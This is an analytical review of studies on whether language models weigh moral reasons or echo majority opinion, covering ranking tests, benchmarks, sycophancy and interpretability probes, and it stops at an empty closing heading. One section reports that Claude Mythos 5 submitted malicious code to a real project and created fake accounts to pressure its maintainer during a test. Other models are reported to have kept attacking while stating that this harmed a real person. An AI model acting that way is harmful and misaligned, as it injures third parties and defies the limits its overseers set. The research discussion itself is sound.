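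Many of the models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 even for statements that divided people. The researchers suspect that instruction tuning and preference training caused this, which would fit the way preference training turns a modest majority into a near-certain answer. A model's output probabilities can therefore poorly reflect how people split, even if its weights encode a good estimate of the split.

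### Whether a model's choices fit a ranking

If a model weighs moral considerations, its choices should also be consistent with one another. If it judges betraying a friend to be worse than insulting a teacher, and insulting a teacher worse than visiting a shrine in swimwear, then it should judge the betrayal worse than the swimwear. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for this consistency in *Do large language models rank moral values?* Their test does not require agreement about which ranking is correct.

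The researchers used one-sentence descriptions of seven kinds of wrongdoing: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, disloyalty, disrespect for authority, restricting someone's liberty and violating something sacred. Seven kinds make 21 pairs, and for each pair the model had to say which situation was morally worse. The researchers did this with six groups of descriptions, from the most severe wrongs to the least, and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model.

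The five models, queried between January and April 2026, were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast. The researchers recorded the probability that each model's first token would be "1" or "2", and compared these probabilities with three standards.

| Standard | What it requires | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Loose ranking | One ranking exists that the model follows with a probability of at least 50% in every pair | 36 of 60 |
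| Strict ranking | The same, but with a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture of rankings | The probabilities could result from picking one of several rankings at random each time | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, meeting the loose standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the strict one in six.

The models' choices fit a ranking in 36 of 60 sets. A model that chose at random in all 21 pairs would meet the loose standard only about once in 400 sets, so the choices clearly had some structure. But much of that structure depended on which description came first. When the researchers reversed the order within each pair, either the ranking or the choices that violated it changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst wrong to the second least bad.

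A model that strongly prefers the first option can produce a perfect ranking of the seven wrongs, and so pass a consistency test, without comparing them. If the pairs always list the wrongs in the same sequence, a model that always answers "1" will rank them in that sequence, and in the opposite one when the order is reversed. Grok's ranking in that set was almost completely reversed.

If every annotator ranked the seven wrongs consistently, the share choosing each option would always meet the mixture standard, even if their rankings differed, because picking an annotator at random amounts to picking a ranking at random. A model whose probabilities matched those shares would therefore pass in every set, but no model passed in more than five of its 12 sets, so the models' probabilities did not accurately reproduce such a vote. The models could still have been estimating the majority view,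 because preference training tends to exaggerate majorities, which can distort the shares enough to fail the standard.

### How averaging can create a ranking

Researchers often average a model's answers over many wordings or cases before analysing them. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair, four of the five models met the loose standard. Their rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. The same four met the mixture standard, including Gemini, which had not met it in any single set. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from their separate sets.

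A made-up example with three wrongs, A, B and C, shows how this can happen. Each percentage is the probability that the model judges one wrong worse than another.

| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Set 2 | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In set 1 the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, which no ranking allows. Set 2 has the same cycle in reverse. The averages fit the ranking A, B, C perfectly. Pooling inconsistent answers thus produces what looks like a consistent model, the reverse of the doctrinal paradox, in which pooling the views of consistent people produces an inconsistent group.

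Wasson and colleagues conclude that averaging created the ranking rather than revealing an existing one. That may be too strong, because averaging over both orders is also the standard way to cancel a preference for the first option, and there could still be a weak but real ranking. However, the average ranking may simply reflect severity. People had rated the physical harms as more severe than the disloyal acts in all six groups, so a model that responded only to severity would also put physical harm above disloyalty.

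Most people in an earlier experiment also ranked physical harm first and disloyalty last, so the averaged answers are equally consistent with a stored majority view and with weighing the case. A user also gets one answer to one wording rather than an average, and that answer can depend on which of two things the user mentions first.

The researchers turned off the models' reasoning for all of these answers because they could not extract the probabilities they needed after a model had deliberated. They note that models allowed to elaborate sometimes reach different conclusions, and that reasoning might make the choices more consistent. The results also exclude Claude models, which do not provide token probabilities.

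### Finding what matters in a case

The descriptions in that experiment left little doubt about what was wrong with each act. In a real request, an assistant may first have to find the relevant facts among many others.

Kilov and colleagues tested this in 2025 with two experiments on six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. In both, the models and members of the public read 12 moral scenarios, listed the relevant features, weighed them and reached a conclusion. Nearly 600 assessors then compared pairs of answers. The first experiment used scenarios from published research, in which almost every detail mattered. The second used new scenarios that mixed relevant features with irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words.

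On the published scenarios, no model did worse than the public on any of the five skills tested, and four did better at identifying relevant features. On the new scenarios, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse than the public at identifying relevant features, while the other three models did about as well as the public. The researchers fitted the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, so their estimates convert into win rates. Claude's list of features would beat an answer from the public about 53% of the time on the published scenarios and about 41% on the new ones, a moderate decline.

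The comparison put the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because the researchers selected the best of several human answers for each scenario. It also relied on pooled verdicts from lay assessors, the kind of evidence whose value is in question when developers train on preferences. In the second experiment, these assessors rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than the public's. Philosophers may be no better at this task, or the assessors may have failed to recognise better answers.

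*MoReBench* (2025) relies on experts instead. Fifty-three people trained in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging how a model reasons about 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether it mentions a particular person's interests or explains why one consideration outweighs another. A language model then checked the reasoning of 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against the criteria for half the dilemmas.

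On average, the models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, 52.7% of those about identifying relevant considerations and 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other. (These averages come from the benchmark's table of results, but its text gives 41.5% for weighing.) A high score for avoiding harm is easier to achieve, partly because a model can satisfy a criterion against giving particular bad advice by saying very little.

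The low scores do not necessarily mean poor reasoning. Experts who wrote the best analyses they could of 30 of the dilemmas, in about 500 words each, averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1. Smaller models often scored higher than larger ones from the same family, apparently because they wrote out more steps. For many commercial models, the benchmark could use only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out considerations the model covered.

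In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (June 2026), Zhu and Lazar argue that the benchmark underestimates models because it gives them a different task from the one the experts did. The experts listed everything a good analysis should contain, while the models discussed the dilemma. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write such lists for 100 of the dilemmas, the lists covered most of the experts' points.

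| Model | Experts' points covered by the model's own list | Score for its open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar also examined 100 dilemmas on which the experts' lists seemed to have the most to add. Even there, points found only in the lists by 11 models outnumbered points found only in the experts' lists by 2.26 to 1. Zhu and Lazar judged that 44% of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting these criteria raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

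This is good evidence that a model can know about considerations it leaves out of an open discussion. It is weaker evidence that models weigh those considerations well. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, listed almost as many of the experts' considerations as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but scored 17 points lower when it had to discuss the dilemma. Pretraining text contains many discussions of what matters in moral dilemmas, so a model could list considerations from memory without being able to tell which should decide the case.

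### Details that should make no difference

A model that weighs reasons should also ignore details that don't matter. The order of two descriptions is one such detail, and Zhu and Lazar cite others. Shaw and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant emotional material could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Kilov and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Albrecht and colleagues reversed models' verdicts by rewording scenarios without changing their moral content.

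Irrelevant details sway people too, so an accurate vote estimator would reproduce some of these failures. Cheung and colleagues (2025), whom Zhu and Lazar also cite, reported that models' moral decisions show stronger cognitive biases than people's do. At first this seems to count against vote estimation, because a good estimate should be exactly as biased as people are.

But preference training could cause the amplification by turning a small bias in the annotators into a large one in the assistant. Suppose a change of wording moves support for an answer from 45% of annotators to 55%. If the starting model has no preference between the answers and the penalty for moving away from it is typical (β = 0.1), the formula for the trained assistant gives that answer a probability of about 12% under the first wording and 88% under the second. The study does not establish that this happened, but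 amplified biases are at least as consistent with an assistant that learned a majority view as with one that weighs reasons badly.

### When popular belief is wrong

Estimating a vote and weighing reasons should produce different answers where most people are mistaken. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) used factual claims that most people get wrong. Its prompts began with obvious examples labelled true or false, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. The model then had to label either a surprising truth, such as a day on Mercury lasting longer than a year there, or a common misconception.

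The researchers tested OLMo 3 and Apertus, two open model families, at many points during pretraining. Accuracy on the surprising claims rose and fell from one point to the next, so the models did not steadily get better at separating what is true from what sounds true. Their performance on ordinary benchmarks was stable. The swings could be extreme on other tests in the study. In one, the answers to the worked examples were 1, 2 and 3, and the model could either solve the next sum or continue the series. OLMo 3 32B solved 81% of these sums at one point, none shortly afterwards, and 82% soon after that.

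These models had not yet had any preference training, so the tendency to go by what sounds true can arise in pretraining. Annotators' votes are therefore not the only possible cause when an assistant repeats a popular misconception.

The prompts are also ambiguous, as in the problem of the vault and the diamond. In every labelled example, the truth matches what most people believe, so a model could reasonably treat the task as labelling claims the way people would. "False" would then be the expected answer for the claim about Mercury. A model that answers wrongly may therefore still represent the truth but have inferred the wrong task from the examples.

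A comparable test of an assistant could use a medicine that most people wrongly believe is dangerous to stop. The tester would ask, in separate chats, whether stopping it is dangerous, what most people think, and which of two replies is better, one with a needless warning and one without. If the assistant answered the first two questions correctly but preferred the reply with the warning, it would be following majority opinion over its own knowledge. If it got the first question wrong, the test would show only a gap in its knowledge.

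### Deferring to the person who asks

A more direct way to test for deference is to tell a model what other people think. The sycophancy hints in Young's experiments came close to such a test and changed some of the models' answers, but each hint gave one person's opinion, not a vote. Because a vote can also be evidence about the case, a tester could vary who the voters were to separate deference from a sensible use of evidence. If a model weighs reasons, a report that most pharmacists preferred the withdrawal warning should influence it more than the same report about passers-by.

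Sycophancy in ordinary conversation also involves deference, but usually to the user rather than to people in general. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) cites results from the ELEPHANT benchmark showing that models tend to protect users' self-image and affirm both sides of moral conflicts. An assistant that tells each of two quarrelling flatmates that they are in the right is not following the merits of the dispute. It is not following the majority view either, since most people who heard both accounts would presumably favour one side or blame both.

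Such an assistant may instead be estimating how one particular person will vote. In datasets such as PRISM and LMArena, the person who writes the request also judges the replies, so training rewards a model for predicting what that person would like to hear. A model does not necessarily learn this from the votes, however. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their small reward model had not simply learned to favour replies that accepted the user's framing.

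Nguyen and colleagues considered whether sycophancy could explain their results, because the models' answers might have been fitted to what the questioner wanted to hear. They tried several versions of the prompt with some GPT models, including versions that clarified the model's role in the survey or asked for its reasoning. The responses suggested that the answers were the models' own. This is some evidence against sycophancy, but it depends partly on the reasons the models gave, which may leave out sycophancy's influence.

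### Disagreeing with a community

Assistants don't always follow the majority view. In April 2026 van Nuenen had four inexpensive models answer 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers about their relationships and readers vote on the replies. Van Nuenen then compared each answer with the highest-voted comment that met a minimum length. One measure was how far the wording favoured leaving a partner over staying, on a scale from 0 to 1.

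| Source of advice | All posts | Posts where at least 70% of comments favoured leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Top comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The second column covers 153 posts, mostly about clear abuse, infidelity or threats to someone's safety. In one post that van Nuenen examines closely, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter called this controlling behaviour and told her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1 nano's response described her frustration as understandable and suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

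The models used terms like "red flags" about as often as the commenters, so they seemed to identify many of the same problems. Van Nuenen also had the four models classify the posts. On the 891 posts that all four put in a category involving harm, the models' average for leaving was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the top comments. Van Nuenen concludes that the models recognise harm but hold back from telling people to act on it, however clear the situation is.

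The figures do not quite support the last part of that conclusion. On the posts with the strongest consensus, the top comments' score was 50% higher than on all posts. GPT-4.1 nano's was 68% higher and Ministral's 70% higher, so these two models responded proportionally more than the forum did. The models' average was also higher on posts where all of them identified harm (0.39) than on posts where none did (0.28). Their advice is more cautious overall, but it does change with the case. Van Nuenen selected the 153 posts because people there favoured leaving, which by itself raises the human score and widens the gap.

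The models' departure from this majority doesn't show that they weighed the reasons better, or at all. Annotators who prefer warm, careful replies could produce this kind of advice, in which case the models would be following a different group of people. Developers' instructions could also produce it, by discouraging an assistant from telling strangers to end a marriage after hearing one side. There may also be a good reason for the caution, because leaving a controlling partner without preparation can be dangerous.

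The forum isn't a standard of correctness either. Its voting system rewards blunt, confident comments, and van Nuenen points out that its members agree most strongly on familiar kinds of story, which are not always the most serious. Controlling behaviour accounts for 28% of the posts with strong consensus but only 8% of all posts, while complicated family conflicts rarely produce agreement.

A further experiment with 500 posts gives some evidence that the models had learned more about the forum's views than was apparent from their ordinary advice. When asked to answer as a forum commenter would, they closed 38% of the gap between them and commenters in recommending that people leave, and 48% of the gap in hedging. DeepSeek produced replies like "DUMP HER", while GPT-4.1 nano kept hedging. DeepSeek, at least, could imitate the community's verdict but gave different advice by default, so its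 default advice was not simply an estimate of what this community would say, although it could still be an estimate of what some other group would prefer.

Changing the facts in a post would be more informative than adding more communities. If the post described a partner with a history of violence, the advice should become more urgent and include a safe way to leave. If it described a safe and friendly separation, warnings about danger should disappear. A model that gave the same gentle, reflective answer in all cases would be relying on a style that annotators liked.

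### Recognising harm and causing it anyway

The discussion so far covers models' stated judgements about a case, which can differ from how they act when carrying out a task. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In its first account, AISI could not yet say when the model had realised its actions were real, or to what extent it had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

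AISI then replayed the situation with changes and reported in October that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. If it had been weighing that harm as it worked, the information about the target should have made a large difference.

One explanation is that the model did not accept what it was told. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that it described the maintainer as simulated and attacked even after the prompt made clear that the maintainer was real and should not be attacked. It made this claim more often as the task went on, with no evidence to support it. Anthropic found a similar bias in the model's reasoning in other incidents. Mythos 5 may therefore have failed partly because it did not recognise the reason not to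 attack, and the convenient belief that no real person was there may have removed that reason from consideration.

That explanation fits the other models in the replays less well. In the same investigation, all the tested models except Claude Opus 5.5 continued to attack even while stating, when explicitly asked, that this would harm a real person. Their behaviour is closer to what Fischer and Ravizza would describe as recognising a reason without acting on it.

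Neither weighing reasons nor following the majority explains this behaviour. Most people would condemn an attack on a stranger's software project, so a model that consulted a stored majority view before acting should also have stopped. The models' answers to the question about harm were consistent with both the facts and popular opinion, but their actions were not. The harm may have carried less weight than completing the task, or it may have played no part until somebody asked about it. The models would behave the same way in either case, so distinguishing the two explanations requires examining their internal activity while they work.

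## What is found inside assistants when they judge conduct

Models have attacked a software project while stating that this would harm a real person. Their behaviour does not show whether the harm influenced their decisions too little or not at all. Studies of models' internals have begun with much simpler cases, mostly short phrases and one-sentence scenarios, and with open models of up to 70 billion parameters. These studies can still show which distinctions a model draws when it judges conduct, and which of them affect its verdict.

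### Probes, patching and steering

To build a probe, researchers run a model on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and record the list of numbers that represents each example at one layer. They fit a weighted sum of those numbers that separates the two groups, and test it on new examples. The weights define a direction in the model's activity. A common measure of success is the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

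Even when a probe's AUC is high, the model may not use the information, and the probe may have picked up on wording or learned the distinction itself rather than found it in the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simple probes could learn the distinction themselves by training them on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. The AUC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) addresses wording by measuring how well a classifier does from the text alone.

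Activation patching, which Nadaf used on reward models, copies one component's activity from a run on one prompt into a run on a similar prompt. If the second answer moves towards the first, that component can carry the difference between the prompts. Because patching is a causal intervention, it gives stronger evidence than a probe, but it does not show which aspect of the difference matters. If one reply is both more dangerous and less popular than another, the copied activity may carry either property or both.

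Steering adds a direction to the model's activity while it runs:

h′ = h + α·v

Here h is the activity, v is the direction and α is the strength of the push. If the verdict changes, the direction can influence it. But the model may not rely on that direction without the push. To test this, researchers remove the direction and see whether the verdict weakens. A push can also have unintended effects. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a direction meant to make a model answer "no" that makes it more likely to write "elephant".

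### The same components for cruelty and bad manners

A model could complete "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". The components that influence this choice might respond to moral content, to any standard for judging what people do, or only to the word "morally". Liga, Yu and Magnini designed an experiment to separate these possibilities in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. Their results, from November 2026, cover seven base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and a tuned version of each, all open and with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

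They wrote minimal pairs of short phrases, one better and one worse. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs involve prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host of a party), taste, or the quality of evidence. Descriptive pairs, such as a good or bad harvest, are not about anyone's conduct.

Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which category each was written for. The researchers kept the 227 pairs on which at least four of the five agreed with the intended answers: 80 moral pairs, 107 that involved another standard and 40 descriptive ones. The annotators' moral ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3, averaged 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs that involved another standard.

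Each model received a phrase followed by "is morally" or just "is". The phrase's score was the probability that the next word was one of 14 approving words, minus the probability that it was one of 14 disapproving words. The gap between the two versions' scores measures how strongly the model favours the better one.

The researchers then patched attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block. They ran the worse version with one head's output copied from the better version, recorded how far the score moved, and repeated this for every head. Almost every head had a larger effect on moral pairs than on the original control pairs, which would make nearly all of them look moral. To avoid this, the researchers compared shares instead:

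share of a head on a pair = size of its effect / sum of the sizes of all heads' effects

They had already used a separate set of pairs to pick ten heads in each model that seemed specifically moral. On the new pairs, they divided these heads' average share on moral pairs by their average share on pairs with another standard. The ratio was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 when it did not (0.84 to 0.96). These heads were therefore just as involved when the model judged conduct by another standard, such as a guest's rudeness or a camper's carelessness.

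Choosing different heads did not change this. When Liga and colleagues picked ten heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half, the ratios were 1.04 and 0.99. The heads' role also extends beyond conduct. In 58 further pairs, something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads carried the same share on these pairs as on the pairs about prudence and manners.

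The models also rely on these heads. Replacing their output with its average removed a median of 23% of the gap on moral pairs and 28% on pairs with another standard when the prompt contained "morally". When the researchers did the same to the ten heads on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark, the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios fell by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

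Removing the heads had a less consistent effect when a model had to choose between the two versions, labelled A and B. The effect was larger than that of removing any of the random sets in only six of the 14 models for moral pairs, and in seven for the other pairs. Much of the evidence therefore concerns evaluative words like "good" and "wrong", and may not apply to a model that compares two replies.

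A shared set of components is compatible with weighing reasons. Weighing danger against politeness has to end in one overall verdict, and these heads could help reach it after other components have identified the considerations. But the same components could also serve a model that estimates approval, because people approve of both comforting a child and greeting a host.

The pairs cannot separate these explanations. The researchers kept a pair only if nearly all the annotators agreed on which version was better, so the better action in every pair is also the popular one. This was a sensible way to make sure the pairs tested what they were meant to, but it excluded the cases that would show whether a model represents reasons or only aggregates annotators' judgements.

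The steering results are ambiguous in the same way. Liga and colleagues computed the average difference in activity between the acceptable and unacceptable versions of non-moral pairs. Adding this direction raised the scores of both versions of a pair by 40 to 240% of the gap between them. Scores rose for moral, non-moral and descriptive pairs in all 14 models. The direction could represent "good", "people approve", or little more than a tendency to use positive words.

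### What models register about the standard

Many features that look moral respond to the prompt's last word. Liga and colleagues used 14 sparse autoencoders, trained on seven of the models, and selected features that distinguished moral from neutral prompts. On descriptive phrases ending in "is morally", these features were 70 to 99% as active as on moral phrases with the same ending. For example, a phrase about a harvest after steady rain activated them almost as much as one about cruelty to a child when both ended this way. Without the word "morally", the features' activity on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33% of its earlier level.

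The autoencoders captured very little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so the models may represent moral content in ways these features miss. But a researcher who tested only prompts ending in "morally" would probably have concluded that the features represent moral content.

Other tests found that the models do distinguish which standard is involved. The researchers gave each model five example sentences, then a phrase followed by "is a matter of", and had it predict the next word. Among words for the five standards, the most probable one matched the annotators' choice 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

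This information has only a small effect on the verdict. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers removed the direction associated with moral words, or replaced it with the direction for another standard. The gap on moral pairs fell by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight, and the gap on other pairs fell less or not at all.

The ten heads also show why a probe is not enough. A classifier using their output identified which of the five standards a pair involved 83% of the time, but so did the same kind of classifier using the output of ten random heads. The information is widespread in the network, but the original ten heads carry much the same share of the effect whichever standard applies.

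However, a model can treat the fact that a child will be hurt as a reason against an action without labelling the matter "moral". A more relevant comparison used 23 matched sets in which the same risk falls on the agent or on somebody else, such as driving without fastening your own seatbelt or your child's. The models' gap was clearly larger for harm to others in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and never clearly smaller. Most people would presumably make the same distinction, so an accurate vote estimator would too.

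### Rules and consequences

If a model weighs reasons, it might represent a broken promise differently from a bad outcome. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (October 2026), Shi looked for a related distinction in three tuned models: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B v0.3 and Llama 3.1 8B. The study paired scenarios from existing benchmarks with two kinds of question. One cited a rule and asked whether the action was acceptable, and the other asked the same thing in light of the action's effects on the people involved. Each kind had equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable cases.

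A probe for the kind of question and a probe for the correct verdict gave two nearly independent directions. In Qwen, an example's position along the question direction correlated at 0.90 with the kind of question and at 0.03 with the verdict. Its position along the verdict direction correlated at 0.86 with the verdict and at 0.02 with the kind of question. Results were similar in the other two models.

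Shi then steered Qwen along the question direction. This shifted the log-odds of an "acceptable" answer by 1.7 on average, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 5.6. Steering along two random directions with the same strength changed the odds by factors of about 2.2 and 1.9. The question direction therefore affects verdicts, but perhaps not by changing how the model reasons. A positive push made "acceptable" more likely for both kinds of question, whatever the correct answer was. Shi attributes this to a learned association between rules and permission, but elsewhere in the paper describes the same push as moving the model towards consequences.

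The probes also did badly on new wording. The question probe was right every time on benchmark questions that followed the same templates as the training data, but it classified only 19 of 32 handwritten questions correctly (0.594). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. A keyword list scored 0.750. In a separate test on a benchmark subset where both kinds of question began in almost the same way, a probe trained on the other sources scored 0.517.

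Removing the directions had almost no selective effect on the verdicts. When a question cited neither rules nor consequences, the model's position along the question direction was unrelated to the style of reasoning it used. Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to how someone frames a moral question. Even that sensitivity may depend largely on particular words, and we can infer little from it about which considerations a model would weigh if the question mentioned none.

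### What was there before preference training

All three of Shi's models had already been tuned, so the study cannot show whether tuning created these directions. Researchers can test this by comparing tuned models with base models, because anything already present in a base model did not come from its later preference training.

Liga and colleagues compared how the effects were distributed among heads in each base model and its tuned version. On the new moral pairs, the two patterns correlated at 0.88 to 0.96 for six of the seven base models and at 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B. Tuning changed the size of the effects more than their distribution. On the original pairs, the effects' combined size fell by 48% in Llama 3.2 1B and rose by 20% in Qwen2.5-14B. But the researchers gave the tuned models plain text without the usual chat format, so they would have missed changes that appear only in conversation.

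*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison of 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, again seven base models and their tuned versions. The researchers used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they collected about 200 scenarios and computed a direction by subtracting a model's average activity on contrasting scenarios from its average activity on these. They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, using breaches of ordinary social norms as a control.

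Every base model separated posts about each foundation from the control, though often weakly. The distances were between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations, and the researchers measured each one at the layer where it was largest. Tuning affected model families differently. It increased the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B, but reduced it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B.

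Yu and colleagues also steered the models while they answered a questionnaire about moral foundations. Steering along a foundation's direction raised the model's score on that foundation in nearly all cases. Tuning increased the strength of this effect from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B, but made it two to four times weaker in the four Qwen models.

These results suggest that tuning mostly changes how strongly existing representations affect a model's answers. They cannot separate the effect of preference training from that of other tuning, because tuned models have also learned from written examples of good answers. Steering also measures how a model responds when its internal activations are artificially changed, which may differ from the weight it normally gives a consideration.

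Yu and colleagues conclude that the models organise moral concepts internally and do more than mimic. The evidence for this structure is reasonable, but a model could separate posts about care from posts about loyalty just by recognising their topics. Liga and colleagues found that removing information about the standard barely weakened their models' verdicts. The two findings are compatible, because pushing a model hard along a direction can change an answer that does not normally depend on that direction.

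Finding a representation in a base model doesn't show whether it concerns reasons or popular opinion. Pretraining text describes injuries and betrayals, but also what people condemn, so a model could learn the majority view before any annotator compares two replies.

### Truth and what people believe

Whether a medicine is dangerous to stop is a question of fact, so a model that weighs this reason has to represent the truth separately from what people believe. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) were concerned that a model trained to produce text people rate highly may make errors the raters cannot detect. Without using labels, they looked for a direction in the model's activations that gave a statement and its negation opposite truth values. Across six models, using this direction to answer yes-or-no questions was 4% more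 accurate on average than asking the models directly.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, then proved that properties other than knowledge also meet this condition. In their experiments, such methods found whichever feature was most prominent. They expected later methods of this kind to have the same difficulty distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. A typical annotator would be one such character.

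Researchers can instead train probes on labelled statements. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported AUCs of 0.80 to 0.97 for 11 models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-14B, on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. These scores don't establish that the models separate truth from popular belief, because the wrong answers in TruthfulQA are often the popular ones, and a probe could do well by detecting popular claims and marking them false.

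Probes trained on one dataset scored only 0.39 to 0.66 on others, and a score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. When Cho and colleagues trained on several datasets together, the scores rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in tuned models with at least 1 billion parameters. Steering Qwen2-7B along the direction changed its rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points, so the direction has some influence on what the model writes.

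A broader objection is that truth probes track how plausible or familiar a statement sounds. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to statements, rearranged their word order or translated them, and trained new probes on the results. They tested ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. The less probable the wording was under a model, the less clearly the model's activations separated true statements from false ones. This happened even for questions the model answered correctly in their usual form.

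A model that represented only the meaning of a statement should not lose the distinction so easily. But some of the loss may come from failing to understand garbled text. Haller and colleagues also did not test whether a probe would classify popular falsehoods as true.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests how a truth direction could arise from ordinary text. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model can predict text better by tracking which kind the text contains. If so, a popular error that often appears in otherwise reliable writing could be encoded as true. Bao and colleagues similarly think their probes detect an overlap between fact and widely accepted belief.

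The probes detect more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* re-examines probes for Llama 2 13B and 70B that researchers had trained on statements about cities and tested on negated statements about Spanish translations. The probes were right 96% and 99% of the time, while a classifier given only the wording was right 50% of the time. But people who know about cities and Spanish mostly believe the truth about them, so these statements can't show whether the probes detect truth or accepted belief.

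### Believing what Darwin believed

In June 2026, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B playing 15 characters, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. They used claims that people in a past era accepted but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible aether, and compared them with false claims that people of the time would have rejected.

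A probe told the two kinds of false claim apart with 95.2% accuracy. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the direction that separates truth from falsehood (cosine −0.003).

The right angle is less informative than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Every statement used to train the era probe was false, so nothing in its training would have aligned it with truth. The two kinds of claim also came from different instructions to a language model, one for superseded theories and the other partly for invented historical events. A classifier trained only on the wording would show how much of the 95.2% came from such differences.

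The truth probe's scores are more useful. On average, it gave +0.41 to true statements that people of the era accepted, −1.10 to false statements they accepted and −0.97 to false statements they rejected. If the probe had been tracking what sounded plausible at the time, it should have scored the accepted falsehoods clearly above the rejected ones, but it scored them slightly lower. It could still be tracking what sounds plausible today, because modern texts often describe the aether as a mistake. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track coherence or likelihood.

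They also trained models to play the characters. After ordinary training on in-character answers, Llama could speak as Darwin with little change in what it represented as true. The era's false beliefs moved up by only 0.05 on a scale where the model's average false statement is 0 and its average true statement is 1. When challenged, the trained model defended such a belief only 14% of the time.

A more thorough method used DPO to favour in-character replies, then trained the model on self-descriptions. In Llama, this shifted the false beliefs 0.12 towards being represented as true, and the model defended them 62% of the time. Preference training may therefore be able to change what a model represents as true as well as what it says, although the training on self-descriptions could also be responsible. The shift was still small compared with the change in behaviour. An assistant trained by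 annotators who share a false belief could likewise learn to repeat it while still representing it as false.

### The experiment that is missing

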